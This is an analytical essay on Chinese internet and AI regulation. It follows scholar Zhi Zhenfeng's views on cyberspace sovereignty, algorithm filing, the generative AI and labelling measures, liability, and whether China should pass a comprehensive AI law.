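# Zhi Zhenfeng on cyberspace law and the regulation of AI in China

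## Zhi Zhenfeng's work and the idea of cyberspace sovereignty

Zhi Zhenfeng (支振锋) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on the regulation of the internet and artificial intelligence. Zhi is a researcher at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, and chief editor of the Blue Book on internet rule of law (网络法治蓝皮书), the field's yearbook. "Internet rule of law" is the Chinese official and academic term for governing online activity through legislation, enforcement and courts. Zhi also receives a special allowance that the State Council, China's cabinet, grants to specialists it regards as outstanding.

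Zhi comments in the state press as well as in academic settings. On 3 July 2026 the national law newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报) ran a long interview on AI legislation with Zhi and Dai Xin, vice-dean of Peking University Law School, titled *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), roughly "Put encouraging innovation and supporting development in a prominent place". Less than three hours later Guangming Online, the website of another central newspaper, carried the same text as *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026), so Zhi's words reached general readers as well as lawyers.

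### How Chinese rules rank

Chinese legal rules are ranked, and a lower rule may not contradict a higher one. Below the constitution are statutes (法律), passed by the National People's Congress, the national legislature, or its Standing Committee. The State Council issues administrative regulations (行政法规). Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules (部门规章), often jointly. The most important agency here is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public-facing AI services. Standards bodies issue standards (标准), which set out technical details, and many of these bind a company only where a higher rule refers to them. People's Daily's *以法之力共护清朗网络家园* (2026) gives current examples from most of these levels. In July 2026 the CAC sought comment on a draft statute against online abuse that it had written with other departments. A draft State Council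 regulation on minors' use of the internet also went out for comment, and in April five departments issued interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction.

Official English texts tend to use "law" for everything in this hierarchy. The State Council Information Office counted more than 140 laws on cyberspace in *China's Law-Based Cyberspace Governance in the New Era* (2023), but that total includes departmental rules and even a set of municipal measures from Hangzhou on online trade. The accompanying list names six statutes.

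A departmental rule can create only light penalties of its own, such as warnings and limited fines, while a statute can create much heavier ones. Most of China's AI-specific rules, including the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, are departmental rules. In Legal Daily, Zhi proposes that the systems for algorithm filing (companies register certain algorithms with the regulator), transparency and safety assessment should in due course move from departmental rules into higher-ranking law. Zhi argues that this would strengthen their authority and make them easier to enforce.

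### Reading an expert interpretation

When a Chinese agency issues a new rule, it often publishes signed commentaries on it by professors, researchers or officials. These are called expert interpretations (专家解读). The author explains the main provisions, relates the rule to earlier ones and says why it was needed.

A newspaper commentary by Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, follows the usual structure even though it was not part of an official release. Fang (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢"安全带"* ("Fastening AI's seat belt through the courts"), discusses an opinion of the Supreme People's Court on disputes involving AI. Fang begins with the history, from a national AI plan of 2017 onwards, and then praises what the court settled, such as the rule that a defendant cannot escape liability by pointing out that an AI generated the content. Fang also commends the court for leaving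 room for innovation. The criticism comes only near the end. The court gave no uniform answer on whether AI output can have copyright or whether training a model on other people's works infringes copyright, and Fang thinks the tests for fault are still hard to apply.

Praise in such a commentary is weak evidence of what its author believes, because the format more or less requires it. Someone who thought the rule should not exist would probably not write the commentary. The gaps an author chooses to list and any requests that go beyond the text of the rule are better evidence.

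The same caution applies to Zhi's interview, although it covers a field of law rather than a single new rule. When asked what is new, Zhi restates the 2026 legislative plans of the State Council and the legislature. When asked what China has learned, Zhi credits the "centralised and unified leadership" of the Communist Party's Central Committee and calls the result advanced experience with Chinese characteristics. Many scholars could have given those answers. Zhi later uses the words "personally, I think" (个人认为) to introduce four priorities for the next three to five years, including the proposal to raise the rank of algorithm filing. That phrase is probably the best sign in the interview that Zhi is moving from summarising official policy to presenting a personal programme.

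### What cyberspace sovereignty covers

Chinese writing on internet law rests on the doctrine of cyberspace sovereignty (网络主权), which holds that each state has the right to govern the internet within its territory and to take part as an equal in governing it globally. Wuhan University, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences drew up one of the fuller statements of the doctrine, *网络主权* (2020) ("Cyberspace sovereignty"), and CASS, Zhi's employer, co-signed it with five other bodies. Because the signatories are institutions, the text is a guide to CASS's doctrine and not to Zhi's own wording.

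The signatories argue that sovereignty has expanded along with human activity. In the agricultural age, people lived and worked mainly on land, and sovereignty meant defending territory. With industrialization, human activity spread to the sea and the air, and sovereignty expanded to cover them. The signatories conclude that because cyberspace has now merged with ordinary life, sovereignty covers it too, as a "natural extension" of what states already have.

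By their definition, a state holds supreme authority at home, and independence from outsiders, over the network facilities, actors and conduct within its borders, and over the related data and information. They derive two rights from this: independence entitles a state to choose its own path of internet development and model of governance without outside interference, and equality entitles it to help write the international rules, on the principle of sovereign equality in the UN Charter.

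China's government used the same definition in its paper for a UN working group on information security, *中方关于网络主权的立场* ("China's position on cyberspace sovereignty"). The paper matches the 2020 text almost word for word and sets out the remaining rights in detail. Jurisdiction covers making laws, administering them and judging cases. It can also extend to conduct abroad that has a "genuine and sufficient" link with the state, provided the state acts within recognised international law. A right of defence lets a state build up its cybersecurity and take lawful measures to protect its interests.

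The first step is not unique to China. In June 2013 a UN group of experts from fifteen governments agreed that sovereignty applies to a state's jurisdiction over information technology infrastructure on its territory. The Chinese definition also covers "data and information". A government can regulate an industry by claiming sovereignty over cables and servers. If it also claims sovereignty over information, it can treat foreign complaints about censorship as interference in its domestic affairs.

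Vivek Krishnamurthy, a legal scholar, disputes the premise that territorial sovereignty applies online as it does offline, while accepting that most lawyers have held this view for a quarter of a century. In *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty* (2025), Krishnamurthy argues that people experience cyberspace as a place of its own, and that international law has no safeguard to stop states from using their sovereignty to splinter the internet into national networks. The argument is directed at a worldwide consensus, which democracies share, rather than at Zhi or China in particular. It still applies directly to China's position paper, which recommends restraint and reciprocity when a state seeks other countries' help with jurisdiction abroad but sets no comparable limit on the right to choose a model of governance at home.

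### Why law, and what is wrong with the global order

The domestic case for internet rule of law is that the internet creates wealth but also fraud, abuse and leaks of personal data, and the state should deal with these problems as it does elsewhere. The State Council Information Office states as a principle that law-based governance "applies equally in cyberspace", and says the purpose is to let the internet develop in good order, not to hold it back.

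Dai Xin, Zhi's fellow interviewee in 2026, had examined this reasoning in *重新发现社会规范* ("Rediscovering social norms", 2019). Dai observed that officials, academics and the public had long blamed trouble online on gaps in the law. They therefore saw more law as the natural remedy, until it covered the whole internet. Dai did not dispute that formal rules had been scarce, but warned that social norms also regulate behaviour online, and that lawyers who look only at legislation will misunderstand how order there comes about.

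At the international level, the argument for cyberspace sovereignty begins with a complaint about unequal power. In December 2015, President Xi Jinping told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that reform of global internet governance should start with respect for cyberspace sovereignty. Shortly afterwards, Du Xiao (2015), a commentator for Legal Daily's website, wrote that countries with advanced internet technology hold a dominant position and a louder voice in the existing order, and that they easily abuse this advantage at other countries' expense. Du thought common rules would help, but that cultures differ too much to agree on them quickly. Du proposed law as the common ground instead, because nearly every modern state professes to follow the rule of law, whatever its actual level.

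The argument that law can serve as common ground holds only if governments mean roughly the same thing by "law", and critics of China's internet policy dispute that the Chinese government means what other governments do.

### From the internet to AI

Chinese officials and scholars have applied the doctrine to AI with few changes. At the Wuzhen conference of November 2025, the session on law-based cyberspace governance was largely about AI. In *Officials call for legal 'red lines' to guide AI growth* (2025), Jiang quotes Vice-Minister of Justice Li Mingzheng promising to "precisely set legal red lines and high lines" for the technology.

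Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University developed the theory further in a journal of CASS's own university. In *人工智能治理中的技术自主权* ("Technological autonomy in AI governance"), Zhao (2025) asks whether a sovereignty defined by cyberspace can cover AI. Zhao argues that sovereignty must include "technological autonomy", because cyberspace rests on information technology and a state's security and development now depend on that technology. A state would then have the right to manage its own technological development, to choose its partners and to take equivalent countermeasures. The right to countermeasures would give it a legal basis for retaliating against another country's technology restrictions.

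Zhi's own remarks on the subject are milder. The last of Zhi's four personal priorities in the Legal Daily interview is to link China's AI legislation with reform of the global governance system. Zhi wants China to turn the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles it put forward in October 2023, into practical measures. Zhi also wants China to support equal, open and mutually beneficial international exchange "on the premise of safeguarding national security". The interview also includes a request that lawmakers back basic research and work on key technologies so that China's technology becomes "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控).

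Equality between states and security as a precondition both belong to the sovereignty doctrine, but Zhi does not use the term in the interview. Zhi also does not mention the United States, its export controls on chips, bans on Chinese platforms or the United Nations. Zhi discusses technological autonomy as industrial policy, covering funding, intellectual property, and the training and recruitment of talent, and proposes nothing like Zhao's right of countermeasure. It seems likely that Zhi ranks autonomy so high because of foreign restrictions, but Zhi does not say so.

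Other Chinese scholars are blunter in similar outlets. In *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, a conversation translated by Tracking People's Daily, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University accuses "a few countries" of decoupling and of building "small yard, high fences", the usual Chinese shorthand for American technology controls. Xue says that a handful of technologically powerful countries cannot decide the governance of AI, and wants the UN to be its main channel. The other two scholars also favour a UN-centred framework. None of the three expects a grand bargain between the great powers soon, and the American position gives them little reason to. Gao and Liu report in *联合国大会热议人工智能发展* (2026) that President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States wholly rejects any "globalist" scheme for regulating AI.

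Dai gives a different reason for taking part in global governance. In Dai's view, China would earn international credibility on AI through a sound and workable legal framework at home. Zhi speaks of contributing "Chinese wisdom and solutions", which more or less assumes that China already has this credibility.

### Rule of law or rule by law

Critics outside China often reply that this is not the rule of law but rule by law, in which the government uses law as an instrument and stands largely above it. Under the rule of law, in the usual Western sense, law also binds the government, and courts can hold officials to it.

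In *Laying Down the Law* (2025), the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, reviews the CAC's first comprehensive annual report on internet rule of law, a 278-page document, and writes that "rule by law" would be the more accurate term. Its best evidence is a passage in which the CAC cites the "increasing diversity of opinions and groups" online as a reason to expand its work. The article is short and mostly asserts the distinction between the two terms rather than arguing for it. It criticizes the regulator and does not mention Zhi.

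Official texts further support the charge. The State Council Information Office opens its chapter on legislation with the sentence "The law is a powerful tool for governing a country". The CAC drafts statutes, issues departmental rules and enforces them, so it writes much of the law that would have to restrain it.

Some evidence points the other way. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 sets rules for how state agencies handle personal data, so on paper, at least, it binds them as well as companies and citizens. Chen and Xu, who studied the protection of minors and the regulation of content, reject the view of Chinese AI governance as a state-run monolith and find that companies and social groups help produce the norms. The government makes a similar point about itself. According to People's Daily, the CAC has gathered more than 4,000 comments on draft rules since 2025 through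 local contact points, including a neighbourhood centre in Shanghai where residents and platform representatives discussed the draft on minors. Wide consultation, however, does not address the criticism that no court can overrule the regulator.

Li Honglei, a colleague of Zhi's at the CASS Institute of Law, came closer to the real issue about a decade ago, arguing in *论互联网的规制体制* ("On the regulatory system for the internet") that the state should regulate the internet more openly and in closer accordance with the law, and hand more of the work to industry bodies. A scholar at the institute could evidently publish a call for limits on the regulator at that time.

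Zhi does not address the objection in the Legal Daily interview. Zhi does say a good deal there about citizens' rights, calling for a ban on the illegal collection of personal information, protection against discriminatory algorithms and better remedies for people harmed by AI. But Zhi wants the law to settle the liability of AI developers, providers and users, and does not include the state among them. Zhi's stated reasons for putting algorithm filing into a statute are authority and enforcement. A statute could also limit what the CAC may demand from a company, which would be a rule-of-law reason in the critics' sense, but Zhi does not give it. Zhi does ask regulators to be tolerant and let companies experiment and correct their mistakes, but presents this as good innovation policy, not as a legal limit on the regulator.

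## Rules for algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labels, 2021 to 2025

Between December 2021 and March 2025, the CAC and its partner ministries issued four rules on AI, each aimed at one technology or one problem. Officials call this way of legislating "small, quick, nimble" (小快灵). Zhi's Legal Daily interview came after all four had taken effect, so Zhi's views in it are a retrospective judgement on the system. They mostly concern the tools that the rules share, such as filing, safety assessment and liability.

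### Recommendation algorithms

The first rule covers algorithms that choose what people see online, rank search results, assign orders to delivery riders or generate content. IAEL's *Regulating AI in China* (2024), a chapter in an entertainment lawyers' yearbook, lists it first among the four regulations that matter most for AI. Since March 2022, companies have had to tell users that they use an algorithm and let them switch off personalised recommendations. They may not use a customer's profile to charge that customer an unreasonable price. A service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also file its algorithm and a self-assessment of its risks with the CAC within ten working days of launch.

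Zhi wants the rules on filing, transparency and safety assessment to have a higher legal rank, which could allow larger penalties. A company that ignores the filing duty risks a fine of at most 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 US dollars), which is very little for a large platform. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, which is a statute, the fine for a serious violation can reach 50 million yuan or five per cent of the previous year's turnover.

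Zhi calls for protection against discriminatory algorithms, but the law has less of a gap here, at least for prices. The same statute already forbids unreasonable price differences that result from automated decisions. Customers struggle to prove such differences because they can't easily see what price the app offered someone else. Better remedies, which Zhi also wants, would probably help them more than another ban.

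### Deepfakes

The provisions on deep synthesis took effect on 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The ministerial order is dated 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the provisions were written more for face-swapping and cloned voices than for chatbots.

The rule divides duties among the companies that offer such a service, their "technical supporters", and users. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, lists real-name verification, management of content and training data, and labels on synthetic content among the main obligations. Anyone who wants to edit another person's face or voice must also get that person's separate consent.

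The provisions also impose political duties alongside these protections. They require services to keep to the "correct political direction" and bar anyone from using the services to harm the national image. Neither providers nor users may use them to make or spread fake news. Anyone who reposts news made with deep synthesis must take it from an outlet on the state's list of approved news sources, so reposting even a true report from an unapproved source would break the rule.

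Zhi's demands in 2026 for a ban on illegal collection of personal information and for better remedies fit the consent rule well. The provisions require a company to ask for consent, but they do little for a person whose face someone has already used, who has to sue under the Civil Code or complain to a regulator.

### The generative AI measures, from draft to final text

ChatGPT's success prompted the CAC to publish a draft rule on generative AI on 11 April 2023. Three months later it issued the Interim Measures jointly with six other bodies, including the ministries for science and industry and the state planning commission. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, report that public feedback led to substantial revisions. Their law firm, Han Kun, also published a line-by-line comparison of the two Chinese texts. These are the main changes:

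| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Services to the public in China; research and internal use fall outside |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
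| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the regulator; no three-month deadline |
| Safety assessment and filing | Every public service | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties of its own | Warnings, suspension or termination of the service, fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension; no fines |
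| Stated approach | Support for innovation in basic technology | "Inclusive and prudent" supervision, graded by type and risk |

Of these changes, the exclusion of research is the most useful to laboratories. Under Article 2 of the final text, a company, university or industry body may develop a model and use it internally without following the measures, as long as it offers no service to the public in China. No provider of a language model could have met the original duty to generate only true and accurate output, because such models sometimes produce false statements.

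PwC's client note on the final text (2023) interprets the deletion of the fines as a preference for guiding companies to correct mistakes before punishing them, which seems right. But the deletion matters less than it might seem, because the fines were small and the measures expressly keep companies subject to fines under the cybersecurity, data and personal information statutes. A company that leaks its users' conversations, for example, can still be fined under those statutes.

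Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* ("The balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules"), describes the draft as extremely heavy on control and the July text as a sharp turn towards innovation. This fairly describes the burdens on industry, but the final text both loosened and tightened the list of forbidden output. It narrowed "false information" to "false and harmful information" and dropped a vague ban on content that might disturb the economic or social order. It also added two political bans, on content that endangers national security and interests and on content that damages the national image. Both were already in the deep synthesis provisions.

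According to the official questions and answers on the measures, generative AI brings opportunities as well as false information, privacy violations and bias, so the state should give equal weight to development and security. Zhi's position three years later is similar, and the tolerance Zhi asks of regulators roughly matches how the July text treats a first violation. Under the April draft, a company that failed to correct its violations could have lost its service permanently.

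That tolerance is in some tension with Zhi's wish to give algorithm filing more force. A statute with large fines would make a start-up more careful about filing, and possibly about launching at all. The two are compatible if the statute reserves heavy penalties for companies that refuse to correct a fault. The July text is a model for this, since it provides for suspending a service only after a company refuses to correct a fault or in serious cases.

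### Who answers for what a model writes

Information content governance, the regulation of what online services may publish, recommend or generate, developed around platforms. A social network has to find and remove unlawful posts written by its users. A chatbot, however, generates an answer only when someone asks for it, and removing one bad answer does not stop the model from producing it again for the next person in slightly different words.

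The Interim Measures give the provider the legal responsibility of a content producer, which is closer to a publisher's position than to a host's. They also require the provider to correct the model itself, for example through further training. *A Red Flag*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, calls the liability under the measures outcome-based, meaning that a company can be in breach because of the text its model produces even if it took reasonable care.

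In *China's Zero-risk Approach to Generative AI Governance?* (2024), Jiawei Zhang of the Technical University of Munich argues that this requirement is impossible to meet, because language models reproduce problems already present in the information around them and no provider can remove all the risk while those problems remain. The argument is strong against a literal reading of the list of forbidden outputs but weaker against the measures as a whole, because the July text replaced several guarantees with a duty to take effective measures. How strict the system is depends on whether regulators punish single bad answers or persistent failures, and the text allows either.

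Chinese scholars have raised a different objection, that the measures are too vague. *生成式人工智能虚假信息风险与治理研究* ("Risk and governance of disinformation by generative AI") acknowledges that they forbid generating false information, but finds that they lack detail on which regulator is in charge, what it must do and who is liable. It still supports the official approach of "inclusive and prudent" governance. Qin Ruibiao (2024), of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, argues that the regulatory tools of risk grading, platform responsibility and algorithm transparency date from a time when an AI system typically did one job. Now one company may train a general model that many others build into their own products.

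The measures define "provider" to include both a company that supplies a model to others through a programming interface and the company that offers the finished app to the public. Both may therefore count as the producer of the same sentence. The measures do not specify how the two should share responsibility, so in practice contracts between the companies have to settle much of this.

Zhi wants the law to settle the liability of developers, providers and users. This list is more precise than the terms in the Interim Measures, which define providers and users but have no separate category for developers. To that extent, Zhi is asking for the clarity that these critics find missing. Zhi also proposes giving the rules a higher legal rank, but that would not make them clearer. If lawmakers copied "false and harmful information" into a statute without defining it, companies would face the same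 uncertainty and larger fines.

### Labels, and a fake news video

The Labelling Measures, in force since 1 September 2025, turn earlier, looser labelling duties into a detailed procedure. They rank below the other three rules because the CAC and three other bodies issued them by notice rather than by ministerial order. A document issued this way cannot create penalties, so regulators have to punish violations under other rules. If Zhi is right that AI rules need more authority, the labelling duty needs a higher legal rank even more than algorithm filing does, though it is not one of the three systems Zhi names.

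The measures require explicit labels, which users can readily see or hear, such as captions, and implicit labels, which sit in the file's data where users would not normally notice them. The CAC wants the labels to warn viewers and make content traceable. Some apps had visible warnings well before the deadline. In *China advances end-to-end governance of AI-generated content*, Jin (2025) describes a user planning a trip in March 2025 who found a new notice under the app's suggestions, with a request to check the information.

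Suppose a user asks an AI video tool for a news report on a chemical plant explosion that never happened, with a presenter and smoke over a real city, and then posts the result on a video platform.

The tool has to put a visible notice on the opening frame and near the player. A compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, requires the lettering to be at least five per cent of the picture's shorter side in height and to stay on screen for at least two seconds. The tool also writes metadata into the file, recording that AI made the video, the name of the company that supplied the service and a reference number for the content.

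A user can ask for a copy without the visible notice. The provider may agree if its user agreement states that the duty to label now falls on the user, and it must keep a record of the request for at least six months. The metadata stays in the file either way.

When uploading the video, the user must declare that AI made it. Someone trying to deceive the public will not do so, and the platform's own check is meant to catch this. The platform reads the metadata and, if it finds the AI marker, adds a notice saying that the video is AI-generated. If there is no marker but the user has declared the video, the notice says it is possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it marks the video as suspected AI content. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes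 the duties of services and platforms as verifying, disclosing and preserving the labels.

Users can easily remove the labels. Recording the screen produces a new file without the original metadata, and cropping may remove the caption. Doing either to hide the label breaks the rule, but the platform must then rely on detection software, which misses some AI-generated content and flags some content that isn't. A user can also run a downloaded model that never adds a label. The system works best on people who are careless or honest, and on the large companies whose tools most people use.

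Labelling the video correctly would not make it lawful, because the ban on fake news applies to labelled videos too. Viewers can learn from the label how the pictures were made, but not whether the explosion happened.

The user chose the video's subject and posted the result, so is the obvious person to hold responsible. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025), in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* ("Sources of the duty of care of generative AI users"), argue that users exercise control through their instructions, the settings and their choice of where to use the output. From the user's freedom to use AI, they derive a general duty to label and check output, with heavier duties for professionals whose use carries high risk. An ordinary user who believed the video and merely shared it would be in a different position from the person who had it made.

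Under Zhi's three categories, the user would be liable for the deception. The tool's provider would be liable if it left out the labels or did nothing to stop obviously false news reports, and the developer of the underlying model would be liable for faults that the provider could not have found or fixed. This division is an inference from Zhi's call for the law to settle all three parties' liability and from Zhi's tolerance of corrected mistakes. A tool company that labelled the video properly and acted quickly on a complaint would not be liable, whereas the producer's responsibility in the Interim Measures does not clearly exempt it.

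Zhi's list doesn't obviously include the video platform, unless "provider" is meant to cover it. Leaving the platform out would be a serious omission in this case, since its recommendation algorithm may do more than the tool to spread the video. Several months after the labelling rules took effect, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) treated platform governance and the division of responsibility as questions that still needed work in *Challenges and Responses of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Renmin University.

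### Strict on information, lenient on industry

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese regulation, offers an interpretation that explains much of this pattern in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She argues that foreign observers have focused too much on what the rules restrict. In her view, the Interim Measures and various local AI laws also signal that the state wants the industry to grow. The rules help coordinate companies, officials and investors, but give the Chinese public little protection. On this reading, China controls information strictly but treats its AI companies leniently in most other respects.

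The changes between April and July 2023 support Angela Zhang's argument quite well. The CAC removed fines and deadlines that worried companies, but it also expanded the political content that their models may not produce. The deleted fines were small, which also fits her argument, because the state gave up little by deleting them and still sent investors a signal.

The later Labelling Measures are harder to classify. Labels can protect people from fraud and impersonation, and they impose real costs on large companies. They also help the authorities trace a video to the service that made it, which serves information control. The Measures require a warning label on a fake video but give the person whose face appears in it no new right to compensation.

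Zhi accepts the leniency but wants to add to the protection. Zhi's calls for better remedies and for action against discriminatory algorithms imply that the existing rules do not protect the public well, which is close to Angela Zhang's view. They disagree about the leniency. Angela Zhang warns that it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage while regulation falls behind the technology, possibly leading to accidents or even disasters. Zhi considers room for error necessary for progress, and relies on filing and safety assessment to catch the dangerous cases. But the rules require both only of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. They do not cover a model that a company uses only internally, for example to run a chemical plant, however dangerous its mistakes might be.

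## Whether China should pass a comprehensive AI law

The State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress published their legislative plans for the year on 11 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). Both plans mention AI, but neither schedules a comprehensive AI law, which would be a single national statute with general rules for AI instead of separate rules for each technology or use.

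In the preface to its 2026 legislative work plan, the State Council promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" and to improve the law on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. But a lawyer's translation, China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), lists 14 bills for submission to the legislature and 28 more in preparation, none of them about AI. An AI law could still be added under a catch-all for urgent projects that "develop new productive forces" or protect national security.

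On paper, this is a step back. *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, reports that the State Council announced work towards an AI law within months of ChatGPT's success. The State Council's 2023 plan listed the law among the bills in preparation.

The Standing Committee's plan for the year, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills already under deliberation, 19 due for a first reading, and a group of preparatory projects. AI is in the preparatory group with more than twenty other subjects. The bodies responsible are to get on with research and drafting, and the legislature will schedule a debate "depending on circumstances". The Chinese wording does not specify whether the result should be one law or several.

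A preparatory project can move fast once somebody has written a draft. The Lawyers Law was also a preparatory project, and lawmakers were already reviewing an amendment to it in August, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). But the State Council had put that amendment on its list of bills to submit, and it has not listed an AI law.

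In late July Jiang Yi, spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, said that China would move faster on an AI law, according to *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the same commission, spoke of "basic, comprehensive" legislation that would establish the main structure of the system. Tan Jianhang of Caixin (2026) added in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* that China still had no national statute devoted to AI. Three days later the Standing Committee closed a session at which it adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, but none on AI. It did ratify the agreement establishing a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

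### The path Zhi describes

Legal Daily interviewed Zhi between the May plans and these later promises. Zhi says China begins with "small, quick, nimble" rules, which are short, narrowly aimed and quickly made. It then adds special regulation for particular problems, and finally lawmakers fill out the system. China also uses this method outside AI. At a State Council Information Office briefing in May, Vice-Minister of Justice Wu Zeng credited it with rules on supplying cruise ships in port (Huanqiu, *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*, 2026). Wu also promised faster research on comprehensive AI legislation, so the ministry evidently sees no conflict between the method and a comprehensive law.

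Zhi describes the existing law as having three layers. The Civil Code and the Criminal Law provide the general framework, the statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information add more specific duties, and departmental rules such as the Interim Measures deal with new problems as they appear. Zhi also says the AI provision in the amended Cybersecurity Law already gives a solid legal basis for AI that is trustworthy, reliable and controllable.

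That seems generous. The provision, Article 20, has been in force since January 2026. It commits the state to supporting research, building computing and data infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives regulators a provision on AI to cite in a national statute, but it places no specific duty on any company.

Zhi told Legal Daily that China should keep legislating field by field and pass a unified AI law when conditions are ripe. Zhi's first reason is that China's narrow rules have worked. The second is that AI is used in such different industries that separate rules can be more precise, while a law that tries to cover everything may end up as empty principles. The third is that court cases, local laws and experimental legislation can provide experience for a later national law.

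The second reason is the strongest. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that lawmakers took up in August has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, and a traffic law is a sensible place to settle questions that don't apply to chatbots. The traffic law is also a full statute, so legislating by field doesn't have to mean making low-ranking rules, and Zhi can consistently ask for both separate laws and more authority.

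The first reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the interview. Zhi says the small rules have all responded effectively to practical problems, but then lists "key" gaps in the circulation of data, intellectual property and the division of liability. These are mostly questions of ownership and compensation, which a departmental rule has little power to settle.

Provinces and cities are already making their own AI laws. Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) ("Localities scout the way on AI legislation") presents these laws as preparation for more forward-looking rules on AI safety. In Jiangsu province, for example, lawmakers reviewed a draft AI regulation on 29 July. Chen Yuefei (2026), in *“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* ("'Token' enters a Jiangsu regulation for the first time"), reports that they had no national law directly above the regulation to follow. They borrowed from Shanghai and Shenzhen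 to define the AI industry. The draft provides for affordable public computing power for small companies, supports one-person companies and encourages trade in tokens, the units in which a language model processes text. It has some provisions on ethics, safety and crime, but its main purpose is to promote the AI industry.

National lawmakers could learn from Jiangsu which kinds of support companies actually use. They would learn much less about liability, because China's Legislation Law reserves the basic institutions of civil law for national statutes and a province cannot try out its own liability rules. Courts can help more with liability, though the Supreme People's Court has left open the copyright question about training data.

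### When the time would be ripe

Zhi says the timing of a comprehensive AI law depends on whether lawmakers understand the inherent patterns of AI's development, how industries actually use AI, and the existing rules and how regulators apply them. Lawmakers need to know how industries use AI so that they can decide what to regulate and how heavily.

The last two conditions require patient study, and China's first AI rules have been in force since 2022. The first is much harder to apply. Zhi doesn't explain how to tell whether lawmakers have met it, and a technology that changes every few months may never stay stable long enough for them to do so. The condition could postpone the law permanently if read strictly, but it might already be satisfied if read loosely.

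Passing a comprehensive law is not among Zhi's four personal priorities for the next three to five years. For now, Zhi wants lawmakers to work "within the existing framework" of special legislation. This is broadly consistent with the Standing Committee's plan but sounds slower than what the planning commission promised in July and November.

The first of the four priorities is the flow of data, algorithms and computing power. Zhi wants rules on the lawful use of training data, who owns data, how people may trade it and how they should share the income. Zhi says that rules are scarcest in this area and that their absence here holds the industry back most. China could make some of these rules without an AI law. The Copyright Law allows administrative regulations to create further exceptions to copyright, and the State Council's 2026 plan lists a revision of that law's implementing regulations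 among the projects in preparation. The State Council does not say whether it will use the revision to address training data.

### Innovation first, with a safety floor

The headline of the interview comes from Zhi's advice to put encouraging innovation and supporting development in a prominent place. Zhi also repeats the standard official formula that lawmaking must treat development and security as a unity, but Zhi's proposals lean toward development. Zhi thinks China has already built the beginnings of a safety system that covers AI's whole chain and life cycle, and wants regulators to make full use of the existing laws, safety assessments and filing. New laws, in Zhi's view, should concentrate on removing obstacles to the industry. Zhi also asks for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed.

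For the most part, existing law sets the minimum requirements and new law gives AI room to develop. The exceptions are the proposals for more authoritative algorithm rules, clearer liability and stronger protection of personal information.

Dai Xin, the other interviewee, answers only two of the questions in the printed text, and neither is about timing. In the first answer, Dai says China's experience with social media, online games and e-commerce gave regulators tools they could reuse for AI. Asked what else lawmakers should bear in mind, Dai says the law should concentrate on a top-level framework with two parts. One would set out the social values and rights that everyone in the industry must take seriously, and the other would establish who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Dai also wants a safety floor, room for trial and error, clear routes to compliance for companies,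 and social protections that keep the public's trust.

Zhi's worry about empty principles largely does not apply to a law of this kind. The law would mainly set out who makes which decisions, which is quite concrete, so it would not need to regulate hospitals and cars in detail. It could also bind the regulators themselves, which Zhi's proposals do not do. It is unclear whether Zhi would accept such a framework law soon, since the two do not reply to each other.

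English readers can easily miss the difference because China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) runs excerpts from both scholars as one continuous text, with no indication of who said what, and leaves out Zhi's three conditions for timing.

### Scholars who would legislate sooner, and one who would wait

Two years earlier, the prevailing view was less patient than Zhi's. In their introduction to a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"), the journal's editors wrote that speeding up AI legislation had become the mainstream view among scholars, but that its aims, structure and particular rules were still very much in dispute.

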